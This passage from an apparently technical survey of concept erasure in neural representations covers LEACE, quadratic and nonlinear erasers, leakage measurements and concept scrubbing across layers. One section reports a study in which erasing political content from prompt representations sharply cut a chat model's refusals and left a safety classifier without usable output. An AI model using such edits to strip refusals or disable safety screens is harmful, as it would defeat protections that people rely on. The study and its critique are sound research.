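After LEACE, an attacker can still infer tube status among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771. An auditor would miss this leakage by comparing only the attacker's overall score without the diagnosis (0.804) with the score from the diagnosis alone (0.886). LEACE also made the permitted task much harder for a linear probe, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status. TC-LEACE avoids most of the loss with about the same leakage within each diagnosis, but it deliberately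 leaves the overall correlation between the vectors and tube status in place.

Sampling error doesn't explain all of the linear leakage. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images that were to be released, a logistic regression still reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other after LEACE, but stayed close to chance after TC-LEACE. The linear leakage that the formula predicts is therefore real but small here. He and colleagues also tried subtracting the difference between the class means according to each image's true label, much as Oracle LEACE does. This raised a neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis by between 0.066 and 0.142 above its value for the unedited vectors, depending on the encoder, so it made the leakage worse.

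The hospital data provide only one pair of labels, and each test set had 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The 85 pairs of facial attributes in CelebA give broader evidence. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task attribute reached an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 within the task groups, depending on the encoder. They kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance.

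Access to the task label explains little of this leakage, however. On average, attackers without the label scored within about 0.003 of those with it. For the image encoder CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached only 0.579, or 0.619 in the most strongly correlated third of pairs. Nonlinear classifiers account for most of the leakage on faces, with or without the task label.

### Differences in spread and shape

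Suppose both classes are Gaussian with mean 0, but class 0 has a standard deviation of 1 and class 1 a standard deviation of 3. The covariance with the label is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Values far from zero still come mostly from class 1. If the classes are equally common, the best rule predicts class 1 when $|x|$ exceeds 1.57 and is right about 74% of the time. A network with two hidden units can compute $|x|$, with one unit responding to positive values and the other to negative ones. A nonlinear probe can also use differences in skewness or in the correlations between coordinates.

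Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of this kind of information remains in *MANCE*, which tested 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The other 80 use CLIP vectors of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of other attributes to preserve. After each edit, they trained a new neural network with 128 hidden units to predict the erased concept. They defined leakage as the network's test accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

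Across the 39 text settings, leakage averaged 18.6 percentage points after LEACE and 13.6 after INLP. LEACE brought it within half a point of zero in only 5 settings. Sampling error in the class means probably doesn't explain the leakage after LEACE, because the eraser and the probe used the same training examples, and the means were exactly equal in that set. Leakage also varied widely between concepts. According to Avitan and colleagues, linear methods already handle sycophancy, so leakage for gender and safety must be well above the average.

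They also added a projection that removes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most, and leakage fell to 8.9 points. So roughly half of what the probe recovered after LEACE seems to depend on a difference in spread that two dimensions can capture, and the rest on subtler differences.

For faces, Avitan and colleagues found that after erasure with LEACE, INLP or another iterative method, probes were only 4 to 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. This does not necessarily contradict the AUROCs of around 0.9 that He and colleagues found on the same collection, because the two measures differ. If 90% of faces lack an attribute, even a perfect probe gains only ten points over that guess. Avitan and colleagues also trained on 1,200 images per setting, far fewer than He and colleagues did.

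### Training a network on edited data

The probes so far are small classifiers on top of a frozen model. Quirke and Belrose studied what happens when you erase the class label from images and then train an entire network on them. Earlier work suggests that networks learn first from simple statistics, such as class means, and later from more complex patterns. Removing the simple statistics should therefore slow learning.

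Quadratic LEACE, or QLEACE, removes differences in covariance as well as in mean. The proof that linear predictors fail when the class means are equal extends to quadratic predictors if the class covariances are also equal, because a quadratic score's class average depends only on the mean and covariance. QLEACE gives each class its own affine map to a shared mean and covariance. Optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the least change by a chosen measure, determines the shared covariance and the maps that minimise the mean squared change. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, the shared standard deviation is 2, so QLEACE doubles every number in class 0 and multiplies those in class 1 by two thirds.

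QLEACE can add information about the label, as Oracle LEACE can, because each map depends on the true label. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, and QLEACE stretches that range differently for each class, so a network may learn to recognise the difference. ALF-QLEACE, a label-free approximation, avoids this by applying the same map to every image. It first applies LEACE, then projects out only a few directions in which the class covariances differ most, so some quadratic information remains.

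Quirke and Belrose measured difficulty by the area under the curve of validation loss against training-set size, averaged over five runs. Lower values mean the network needs fewer examples. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with each pixel normalised.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
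| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

They report that LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss for every network and dataset they tried, and that widening the networks made little difference. In the table, however, the increase for ConvNeXt is within the margin of error. All the networks could still learn the classes, because erasing the means left plenty of other information about the label.

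QLEACE slowed learning in the two simpler networks even more but backfired in ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, where the measure fell by two thirds. ConvNeXt and Swin, another modern design, at first learned more slowly from QLEACE data than from LEACE data. After about 16 passes through the training set, their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Some small multilayer perceptrons showed the same effect on a different dataset.

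ALF-QLEACE can't backfire in this way, but on images without normalisation it usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions helps the network by partly normalising the data, but their test was inconclusive. They recommend caution with quadratic erasers and consider LEACE the more reliable way to make a feature harder to learn.

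### The cost of nonlinear erasure

LEACE sets the covariance between the label and each coordinate of the representation $X$ to zero. A nonlinear eraser needs to do the same for functions of $X$. If $f(X)$ has zero covariance with a one-hot label for every $f$ in a sufficiently rich family, $X$ and the label are independent, and no classifier can beat a constant guess.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) builds an eraser on this principle. The eraser, Obliviator, adds up the squared covariances over a rich family of smooth functions. This sum is called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce the sum for the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors and, if available, on a task label. The problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator repeats this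 training over many rounds. Earlier kernel methods mapped the vectors into a nonlinear feature space and erased the concept there linearly, so they only protect against classifiers that are linear in that space.

On BERT vectors, Obliviator brought several nonlinear probes close to chance for gender in Bias in Bios and for race in two Twitter datasets. The best competing method left probes 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. LEACE wasn't among the methods compared. Obliviator lost little task accuracy on the two Twitter datasets when it used the task label, but noticeably more when it didn't. The accuracy losses were also smaller for Llama and DeepSeek models than for BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models store profession and gender more separately, so the trade-off partly reflects the model and not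 just a correlation in the world.

MANCE, a method from Avitan and colleagues, trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and computes the direction in which moving each vector would change the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of that direction along which similar, unedited vectors naturally vary, moves the vector a small step along it, and repeats, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the projection for covariance differences.

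Avitan and colleagues compared methods while limiting how much accuracy a probe could lose on a second concept, such as profession when the edit erases gender. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ left an average of 1.6 points of leakage, but it stayed within the limit in only 33 of the 39 text settings. With a limit of three points, its average leakage was zero in the 37 settings where it stayed within the limit. Obliviator left 4.3 points under the one-point limit. It didn't reduce probe accuracy on gender to chance in any of the 13 language models, even when profession accuracy was allowed to fall by five points. This is compatible with Akbari and colleagues' results, since they continued the erasure until the probes failed, however much task performance fell.

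MANCE is also slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes on a modern GPU compared with a few seconds, and it needs the nearest neighbours of every vector it edits. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, which makes it unsuitable for putting edited vectors back into a running model.

Neither method offers a guarantee like LEACE's on real data. Zero leakage for MANCE++ means one type of network failed to recover the concept, and that type closely resembles the one MANCE++ trains against. Avitan and colleagues also selected each method's best step by its leakage on the test set, which favours methods that produce many candidates.

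### The cryptographic argument

*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no practical method can protect a concept against every nonlinear attacker while leaving the rest of the vector useful. The argument rests on the suspicion that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. For example, a vector could contain a person's gender in encrypted form, which an attacker with the key could easily read. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an eraser without the key can't feasibly decode the message, so it can't tell which changes would destroy it and which would only damage other information.

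This is a worst-case argument, which Belrose and colleagues present as a conjecture. Ordinary activations are unlikely to resemble encrypted text, because a network's later layers must be able to decode any information they use. The results for Obliviator and MANCE suggest that erasers can often defeat the probes people train, but they don't contradict the conjecture, which covers all possible attackers. Knowing how the data was generated would help, because one could then remove the concept from that process. Nobody has a description of that process for biographies collected from the web.

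## Effects of erasing a concept at one layer

People usually erase a concept to change or explain what a model does with the edited vectors. Linear guardedness predicts the effect on the output only when a linear classifier is applied directly to the vectors. If the vectors pass through more layers first, only an experiment can show how the output changes.

### Gender and profession in biographies

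*LEACE* tests erasure at a single layer on the Bias in Bios collection of biographies. Belrose and colleagues ran each biography through a frozen BERT and took the last-layer vector for the [CLS] token, which BERT places at the start of every text. They erased gender, coded as two classes, from these vectors and then used logistic regression to predict profession from them.

The measure of bias is the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps across all professions, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

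| | Original vectors | After LEACE, same classifier | After LEACE, refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |
| Correlation of the gap with the share of women | 0.867 | 0.392 | not reported |

*LEACE* presents refitting as a separate step, so the middle column evidently describes the classifier trained on the original vectors. Its accuracy fell by two points and its gap by 58%. Before the edit, women had the largest advantage in the professions where they are most common. This correlation was much weaker after the edit. It fell much less when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted gender words from the text. They used a simpler classifier, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that editing the vectors removes many of the indirect cues that deletion misses.

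Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE on the same vectors, plotting how well a logistic regression could still predict gender against the mean squared change. Only LEACE reduced the prediction to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, since it needs no gradient-based training.

### Why refitting brings back most of the gap

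Refitting the classifier regained 0.8 of the two lost points of accuracy but also undid 65% of the reduction in the gap. An organisation that erases gender and later retrains its classifier on the edited vectors would therefore lose most of that reduction. Choosing Mean Projection instead would not help, because unpenalised refitting gives the same classifier for every eraser with the same null space.

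The gap between women's and men's true positive rates within a profession can return because LEACE equalises only the average scores of all women and all men.

The original classifier learned its weights before gender was erased. Gender helps to predict profession, so the classifier presumably put some weight on the direction that LEACE removes. The edit deletes that direction's contribution, and the classifier can't compensate because its weights are fixed. A refitted classifier can shift weight to the remaining features, and some features that help to identify nurses may also differ between female and male nurses.

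Equal overall averages can even force a gap. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, women had to score $0.6d$ lower than men in the same profession, where $d$ is the difference in score between the professions. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, scores within each group are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels everyone who scores above zero a nurse.

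| | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 71% |
| Female nurses labelled as nurses | 58% | 66% |
| Male nurses labelled as nurses | 79% | 95% |
| Gap | 21 points | 29 points |

Both classifiers satisfy the guarantee exactly, and the one that separates the professions better has the larger gap.

In this example the gap favours men among nurses, which reverses the usual bias. The real gap may have returned in either direction, because squaring discards the sign and *LEACE* does not report a correlation for the refitted classifier. With 28 professions the constraint is also looser, because a difference among physicians can offset one among nurses, so the original classifier could keep a positive correlation of 0.392 after the edit.

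### Part of speech in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested what happens when other layers follow the edit by repeating Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing experiment. This experiment measures how erasing a concept damages BERT's word predictions. They used English sentences labelled with 18 parts of speech and gave each fragment of a split word the whole word's tag. For each of BERT's 12 layers, they erased the part-of-speech information at that layer, ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and recorded the accuracy and loss of the word predictions.

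LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. As a control, Belrose and colleagues projected out 18 randomly chosen dimensions.

Erasing part of speech with LEACE barely harmed predictions until layer 8. The harm peaked at layer 11, compared with layer 6 for INLP. INLP had deleted nearly half of the representation space, so its peak may have little to do with part of speech, and a control that deletes 18 dimensions is far too mild to test this. *LEACE* concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes detect part of speech best at earlier layers.

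The experiment shows that BERT's output depends on something that LEACE removes at layer 11. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers make little use of part of speech, because later layers may recover the erased information. After an edit at layer 6, the vector for "river" still holds much of the word's identity, and the nonlinear functions in the next six layers could use it to recompute that the word is a noun. After an edit at layer 11, only one layer remains. The damage at each depth therefore reflects both how much BERT uses the information and how much the remaining layers can recover.

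The choice of task also matters because BERT could see the words it had to predict, so it mainly had to carry each word's identity through to the output. Near the output, the vectors have to distinguish the correct word from every other word in the vocabulary, and they do this partly through the differences between nouns and verbs. Removing those differences could reduce accuracy even if BERT never used part of speech to analyse the sentence.

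### Matching the size of a random edit

A random control should measure how much damage any edit of the same size would do, but deleting the same number of dimensions doesn't ensure that the edits are the same size. A random direction holds, on average, $1/d$ of the total variance, so deleting 18 random dimensions from BERT removes about 2.3% of it. The 17 dimensions tied to part of speech could hold several times as much, in which case the control would understate the damage from an equally large edit unrelated to grammar.

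The problem is worse when a few directions account for most of the variance in the vectors. At layer 13 of gemma3-4b, a language model with 4 billion parameters, Yamamoto and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for 89.6% of the variance. A randomly chosen direction will almost always account for less than 1%, but a concept direction that overlaps with the dominant one could account for far more.

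One solution is to use a random edit that removes the same energy (squared length) as the erasure. Billa (2026) used such a control in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, which studied which layers change most when a model learns a new task. Billa erased negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT, one concept and one layer at a time, removing one dimension with each edit.

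The test used pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as a statement and its negation. Billa measured the fraction by which the edit reduced the distance between each pair's two vectors.

| Reduction in distance | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

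Under the energy-matched random edits, the average change in these cells never exceeded 0.7% in either direction. LEACE clearly differs from the random edits for negation and sentiment at every layer shown, but its effects are small. Even at layer 11, about 90% of the distance between a sentence and its negation remains. LEACE only makes the averages of the two classes equal, so a particular pair can still differ in many other ways.

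The control rules out the possibility that any edit of this size would have pulled the pairs together. But distances between vectors at the edited layer don't show whether later layers use the concept. To test this, Billa ran five tasks and checked whether each erasure affected the tasks that depend on the concept and no others. Eight of 11 checks passed.

One check failed because BERT was already 96.3% accurate at choosing words such as "not" and "never" in simple template sentences, and Billa considered the task too easy to reveal a drop. Another failed on a task that ranks pairs of sentences by entailment. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved the results on average. Billa attributes the improvement to negation having made some sentence pairs look misleadingly similar or different. The last check failed because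 erasing entailment changed the vectors more than Billa's limit allowed. Billa treats the whole analysis only as supporting evidence, which seems right given its mixed results.

### Political content and refusals

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer political questions, and it is hard to tell whether the refusals are meant to prevent harm or suppress the topic. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* by erasing politics from the models' representations of the prompts. They reasoned that if a model then refused less often, the political content had caused some of its refusals.

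They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or withheld in five countries, and half were prompts considered sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. To fit LEACE, they contrasted 150 of the political prompts with 150 prompts about cultural taboos, which were meant to be just as harmful but not political. They tested two chat models and two models that screen prompts for safety.

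| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals | 63.1% | 14.9% |
| OLMo 7B | Refusals | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| PromptGuard | Prompts flagged as malicious | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Prompts flagged as unsafe | 44.2% | no usable output |

Llama's refusal rate fell by 48 percentage points and OLMo's by 12. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to politics and OLMo much less so, but OLMo refused far less often to begin with, and its refusal rate still fell by more than half.

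The edit may also have damaged the models, which is a more serious concern. Yadav and colleagues defined the refusal rate as the share of complete refusals among all answers, excluding failures such as irrelevant text or a repetition of the question. A broken model could therefore have a low refusal rate without answering anything. They don't report a failure rate after the erasure, but when they asked Llama, without any erasure, whether it could answer questions about the topics of the prompts, 87% of its responses counted as failures. LlamaGuard's collapse also shows that this edit can disable a model. They report no random edit of the same size, which would have helped to separate damage from the effect of politics.

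Yadav and colleagues also fitted LEACE on only 300 prompts, too few to determine the covariance matrix of Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, which have 4,096 numbers each. As the calculations for small samples showed, LEACE can then leave much of the concept in new vectors while changing them in ways unrelated to it. Yadav and colleagues checked the erasure with a logistic regression. On the fitting prompts, its accuracy fell from 100% to 35% for Llama and 46% for OLMo. On the full set, it was 53% for Llama and 1.1% for OLMo.

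These last figures suggest erasure only if 50% is the right benchmark. Every prompt in the full set is political, so a classifier that always answers "political" would score 100% and one that never does would score 0%. A test of guardedness also requires retraining the classifier after the edit, which Yadav and colleagues don't mention doing.

Even if LEACE erased the topic perfectly, refusals could fall because the edit interfered with refusing itself. LEACE removes whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If Llama was more likely to refuse the political prompts than the taboo ones, its vectors may have encoded that difference too, and the edit would have removed part of it along with the topic. Choosing political and taboo prompts that Llama refuses equally often would reduce this problem.

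### Comparing erasure with rewritten text

Researchers also use erasure to estimate how much a concept affects a prediction. To check such an estimate, they need to know the true effect, which requires a second version of the text as it would have been if the concept had been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated such pairs of texts artificially.

For one of their datasets, the researchers specified a causal model in which a disease determines a person's symptoms, and had GPT-4o turn each list of symptoms into a post for a medical forum. To measure a symptom's effect, they changed it, updated anything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the post again, keeping its structure and the invented author's personal details the same. The reference effect is the difference between a model's predictions for the two posts.

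They compared several methods of estimating these effects on two scores. The error distance is the average of three measures of how far the estimate is from the reference effect, where 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of each disease, where 1 is perfect.

| Method, on the disease dataset | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
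|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Alternative posts written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The matching method looks for an existing post that has the changed symptom but otherwise resembles the original, and uses the model's prediction for that post. LEACE performed much worse, with order-faithfulness close to that of random guessing (about one half). The comparison is somewhat uneven because LEACE needs access to a model's internal vectors, so its average excludes GPT-4o.

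LEACE's estimates for individual texts were poor, but it did better at identifying the most important symptoms overall. For one fine-tuned model, the three symptoms with the largest effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. The top three from LEACE and from the rewritten posts each included two of these, and the top three from matching included all of them.

### When a concept has no absent state

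Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the disease dataset. They argue that erasing a concept is well defined when the concept can be absent, as a symptom can. Their other datasets, on job applications and violence against nurses, involve concepts such as gender, race and education. Someone's gender or level of education can be different, but a text about a person with no gender is not a natural comparison. Removing gender doesn't show how a prediction would change if a woman's application came from a man.

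This objection applies to more cases than they suggest, because LEACE doesn't make even symptoms look absent. It moves both class means to the overall mean. If 30% of posts mention a headache, both means end up 30% of the way from the original mean for posts without a headache to the original mean for posts with one. The edit hides whether the author has a headache rather than representing the author as having none.

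For a symptom, a constant shift solves this. Let $p$ be the share of posts with the symptom and $\delta$ their class mean minus that of the other posts. Then

$$r_{\text{absent}}(x) = r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) - p\,\delta$$

moves both class means to the mean of the posts without the symptom. A constant doesn't affect covariances, so the result is still linearly guarded, but the mean squared change increases by $p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. This matches only the average of the posts without the symptom, so individual vectors may still differ from what the model would compute for a rewritten post.

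For gender, no such target exists, and the overall mean depends on the proportion of men and women in the sample. If 90% of biographies describe women, LEACE moves both class means to a point nine tenths of the way from the men's mean to the women's. With equal numbers of men and women, the point is halfway. The measured effect of erasing gender on a man's biography could change with this proportion, even if the model and the biography stay the same.

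Erasing part of speech has the same problem, since every word has one. When Belrose and colleagues erased it from BERT, the later layers received vectors whose average was the same for nouns, verbs and every other class. BERT may never produce such vectors on its own, and some of the damage may come from these unusual inputs.

None of this matters for the fairness application, where the aim is to hide gender from a classifier and nobody claims that the edited vector represents a particular person without a gender.

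### Separating language from meaning

The part that LEACE removes can also be useful. Yamamoto and colleagues wanted language models to answer questions in other languages as well as they do in English, without switching to English in their answers. For each token, they treated the LEACE-edited vector as the meaning and kept the difference from the original vector as the language.

CAROT translates the question into English and runs both versions through the model. At one early or middle layer, it matches tokens with similar meanings in the two versions and moves the meaning part of each non-English token's vector toward that of its English counterparts. It then adds the original language part back, and the model continues from the resulting vectors.

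Yamamoto and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. CAROT improved accuracy significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, by up to 11.2 points. It also beat two simpler steering methods in 10 combinations, but those methods don't use a translation of the question, so part of the advantage may come from the English text.

The experiment was repeated without the LEACE step that separates language from meaning. The difference in accuracy shows how much that step helped.

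| Gain in accuracy from using LEACE, in points | Llama3.1-8B | gemma3-4b | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | −5.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Factual recall | −0.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Open-ended reading questions | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

LEACE helped in nine of the 12 cases, and the average gain across all 12 was 1.9 points. The gains were largest for factual recall in the two smaller models. For Llama, the average effect was slightly negative, mainly because of one large loss.

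LEACE had mixed effects on whether models answered in the language of the question, although preserving the language part should also have kept the answers in that language. The share of answers in the right language was higher with LEACE for Llama on all four question sets, but lower in seven of eight cases for the other two models. CAROT's benefits therefore seem to come largely from aligning the tokens, with LEACE adding a gain in accuracy that varies by model.

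Incomplete separation may be one reason. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the language of sentences from a collection they had not used to fit LEACE. After the edit, it still identified the language of about 50% to 80% of sentences in the 12 languages they had used to fit LEACE, and of nearly all sentences in six other languages. The "meaning" part therefore still contains information about language, which CAROT also moves toward English. They suggest that the different source of the sentences explains some of the remaining accuracy, and that the classifier may have overfitted its small training set.

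Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, used LEACE to find two dimensions in the speech model HuBERT that track how much of a word has passed. In the plane formed by these dimensions, HuBERT's vectors circle roughly once per word. Marking a word boundary after each turn gave an F-score (a combined measure of missed and false boundaries) of 64.3%, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method that looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring vectors. This shows that HuBERT's vectors contain information about word timing, but not whether HuBERT uses it, because the researchers did not erase these dimensions and run the rest of the model.

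### From a change in behaviour to a claim about use

If erasing a concept changes a model's output and random edits of the same energy do not, we can infer that the later computation depends on the part of the vectors that LEACE removed, at least for inputs like those in the experiment. This result alone doesn't show that the model uses the concept itself, because LEACE also removes part of every feature that correlates with the concept.

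For example, a later layer might respond to how common a word is and ignore whether it is a noun or a verb. Suppose the vectors encode word frequency linearly, and frequency has a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ with the best linear prediction of the noun–verb label. LEACE then removes $\rho^2$, or 25%, of the variance in frequency. Word prediction may get worse even though the layer never used part of speech. Comparison with an energy-matched random edit would not reveal the mistake of concluding that it did, because the random edit would usually leave frequency almost unchanged.

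A better test would use nouns and verbs of similar frequency, or erase frequency first and check whether erasing part of speech does further damage. Checks like Billa's also help, since damage to unrelated tasks suggests the edit has removed more than the concept. Rewriting the input is a more direct way to test what the model would do if the concept had a different value, provided the rewrite changes nothing else important.

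How much we can infer from an unchanged output depends on what follows the edit. If a linear classifier reads the vectors directly and LEACE leaves all its scores unchanged, the scores were already uncorrelated with the label. Let $w$ be the weights of one score. If $w^\top P^*(X-\mu) = w^\top(X-\mu)$ for all the data, taking the covariance with $Z$ on both sides gives $w^\top\Sigma_{XZ} = w^\top P^*\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

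This argument fails when there are more layers between the erasure and the output. Those layers may use nonlinearly encoded information about the concept, which LEACE can leave in place, or reconstruct the concept from other information in the vectors. An unchanged output then shows only that the model can produce the same output without linearly encoded information about the concept at that layer.

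## Concept scrubbing: erasing at every layer

If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers can rebuild it. *Concept scrubbing*, which *LEACE* introduced, therefore erases the concept at every layer. Scrubbing was impractical with INLP, which deletes so many dimensions that using it at several layers reduces a language model's output to gibberish. LEACE removes few enough dimensions to make scrubbing possible.

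### How later layers recover an erased concept

One way to recover an erased concept is with a nonlinear function. Suppose a layer represents each word with two numbers, and nouns and verbs are equally common. Nouns are at $(1, 2)$ or $(1, -2)$, equally often, and verbs are at $(-1, 0)$. Only the first number's average differs between the classes, so LEACE sets that number to zero and leaves the second alone. No linear predictor can then distinguish nouns from verbs better than a constant guess.

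Now let the next layer compute $(x_1, |x_2|)$, which takes only a couple of hidden units.

| | Nouns | Verbs | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, original | (1, ±2) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| First layer, after LEACE | (0, ±2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second layer, without the first edit | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Second layer, with the first edit | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

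The absolute value turns a difference in spread into a difference in means, and a linear probe at the second layer separates the classes perfectly.

The other route is context, and it doesn't even need a nonlinear function. A language model holds one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and its attention layers copy information between tokens. Scrubbing part of speech removes the covariance between a token's vector $h_i$ and its own tag $Z_i$. It doesn't remove the covariance between the previous token's vector $h_{i-1}$ and $Z_i$. If an attention layer adds $Vh_{i-1}$ to the vector of token $i$, for some matrix $V$, it also adds the covariance

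$$\operatorname{Cov}(Vh_{i-1},\, Z_i) = V\operatorname{Cov}(h_{i-1},\, Z_i),$$

which is generally not zero. In English, "the" usually comes before a noun or an adjective, so any trace of "the" in the previous vector helps to predict the current tag.

### The algorithm

Concept scrubbing needs a network with $L$ layers, a set of $n$ examples and their concept labels. It goes through the layers in order:

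1. Compute the vectors $H_1$ that enter the first layer, for all examples.
2. Fit LEACE to the current vectors $H_l$ and the labels, and save the resulting matrix and constant.
3. Replace $H_l$ with its edited version.
4. Run layer $l$ on the edited vectors to get $H_{l+1}$, and go back to step 2.

The result is a list of $L$ edits. The scrubbed network applies each edit as new text passes through it, which requires no labels.

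Concept scrubbing fits the erasers one layer after another because an edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer. It would be simpler to fit them all to vectors from a single run of the original network, but once they were switched on together, the later erasers would no longer match their inputs. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applied scrubbing to speech recognition, gives the same reason for the sequential fitting.

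The noun–verb example shows what goes wrong. An eraser fitted to the original second layer removes the direction $(2, 2)$, using

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With the first edit switched on, the means at the second layer differ by $(0, 2)$ instead. The matrix turns this into $(-1, 1)$, so the nouns and verbs are still perfectly separable after both edits. An eraser fitted in sequence, with the first edit already on, would have removed the difference $(0, 2)$.

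If $\delta'$ is the difference between the means once the earlier edits are active, an independently fitted matrix $P$ changes that difference to $P\delta'$, which is zero only if $\delta'$ lies in the null space of $P$.

### Storage or recomputation

Fitting the layers in sequence requires either storing the edited vectors or recomputing them, because the next layer takes them as input. This is true even though LEACE's means and covariances can be computed from a stream of examples.

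Belrose and colleagues stored the current layer's vectors for all examples so that each layer ran only once per example. This took up to 500 gigabytes. Without the stored vectors, fitting each new eraser would require running the text through all the earlier layers again with their edits in place, and the number of layer evaluations would grow with the square of the depth. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, so fitting the erasers would take $1 + 2 + \dots + 31 = 496$ layer evaluations per example instead of 31, or 16 times as many.

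Applying the finished edits takes little computation. If the layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $A$, then $A(Px + b) = (AP)x + Ab$, so one can build the edit into the layer's weights and constants.

### Scrubbing part of speech from Pythia and LLaMA

The main test of scrubbing in *LEACE* covers seven language models that predict each token from the ones before it: four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and three of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 30 billion. The text came from the validation part of the Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models, and from RedPajama, a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, for the LLaMA models. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on $2^{22}$ tokens, about 4.2 million, and measured the loss on another $2^{22}$.

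Neither collection has part-of-speech labels, so spaCy, a language-processing library, assigned them automatically. It makes some mistakes, but these don't necessarily change LEACE's edit. Suppose the chance of assigning each tag depends only on the true tag, and let $C$ be the matrix of these chances. The cross-covariance with the assigned tags is then $\Sigma_{XZ}C$. If $C$ is invertible, the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}C$ span the same space as those of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, so LEACE gives exactly the same edit. Mistakes that also depend on the particular word or sentence can still distort the edit.

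The researchers applied each edit to the input of a Transformer block, just after the normalisation step that rescales it. A Transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and each block normalises a copy of that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Erasing the concept at "every layer" therefore hides it from each block's linear functions but leaves it in the running vector. The output layer uses the final running vector, and *LEACE* mentions edits only at the block inputs, so the concept may still be available to the output layer.

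The researchers compared LEACE with two alternatives. In the first, they applied full-rank SAL, the orthogonal eraser, at every layer. In the second, they drew a new random subspace for each batch of text, with as many dimensions as LEACE removes, and removed it at every layer.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. The loss measures how short a code for the text could be using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring context.

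| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
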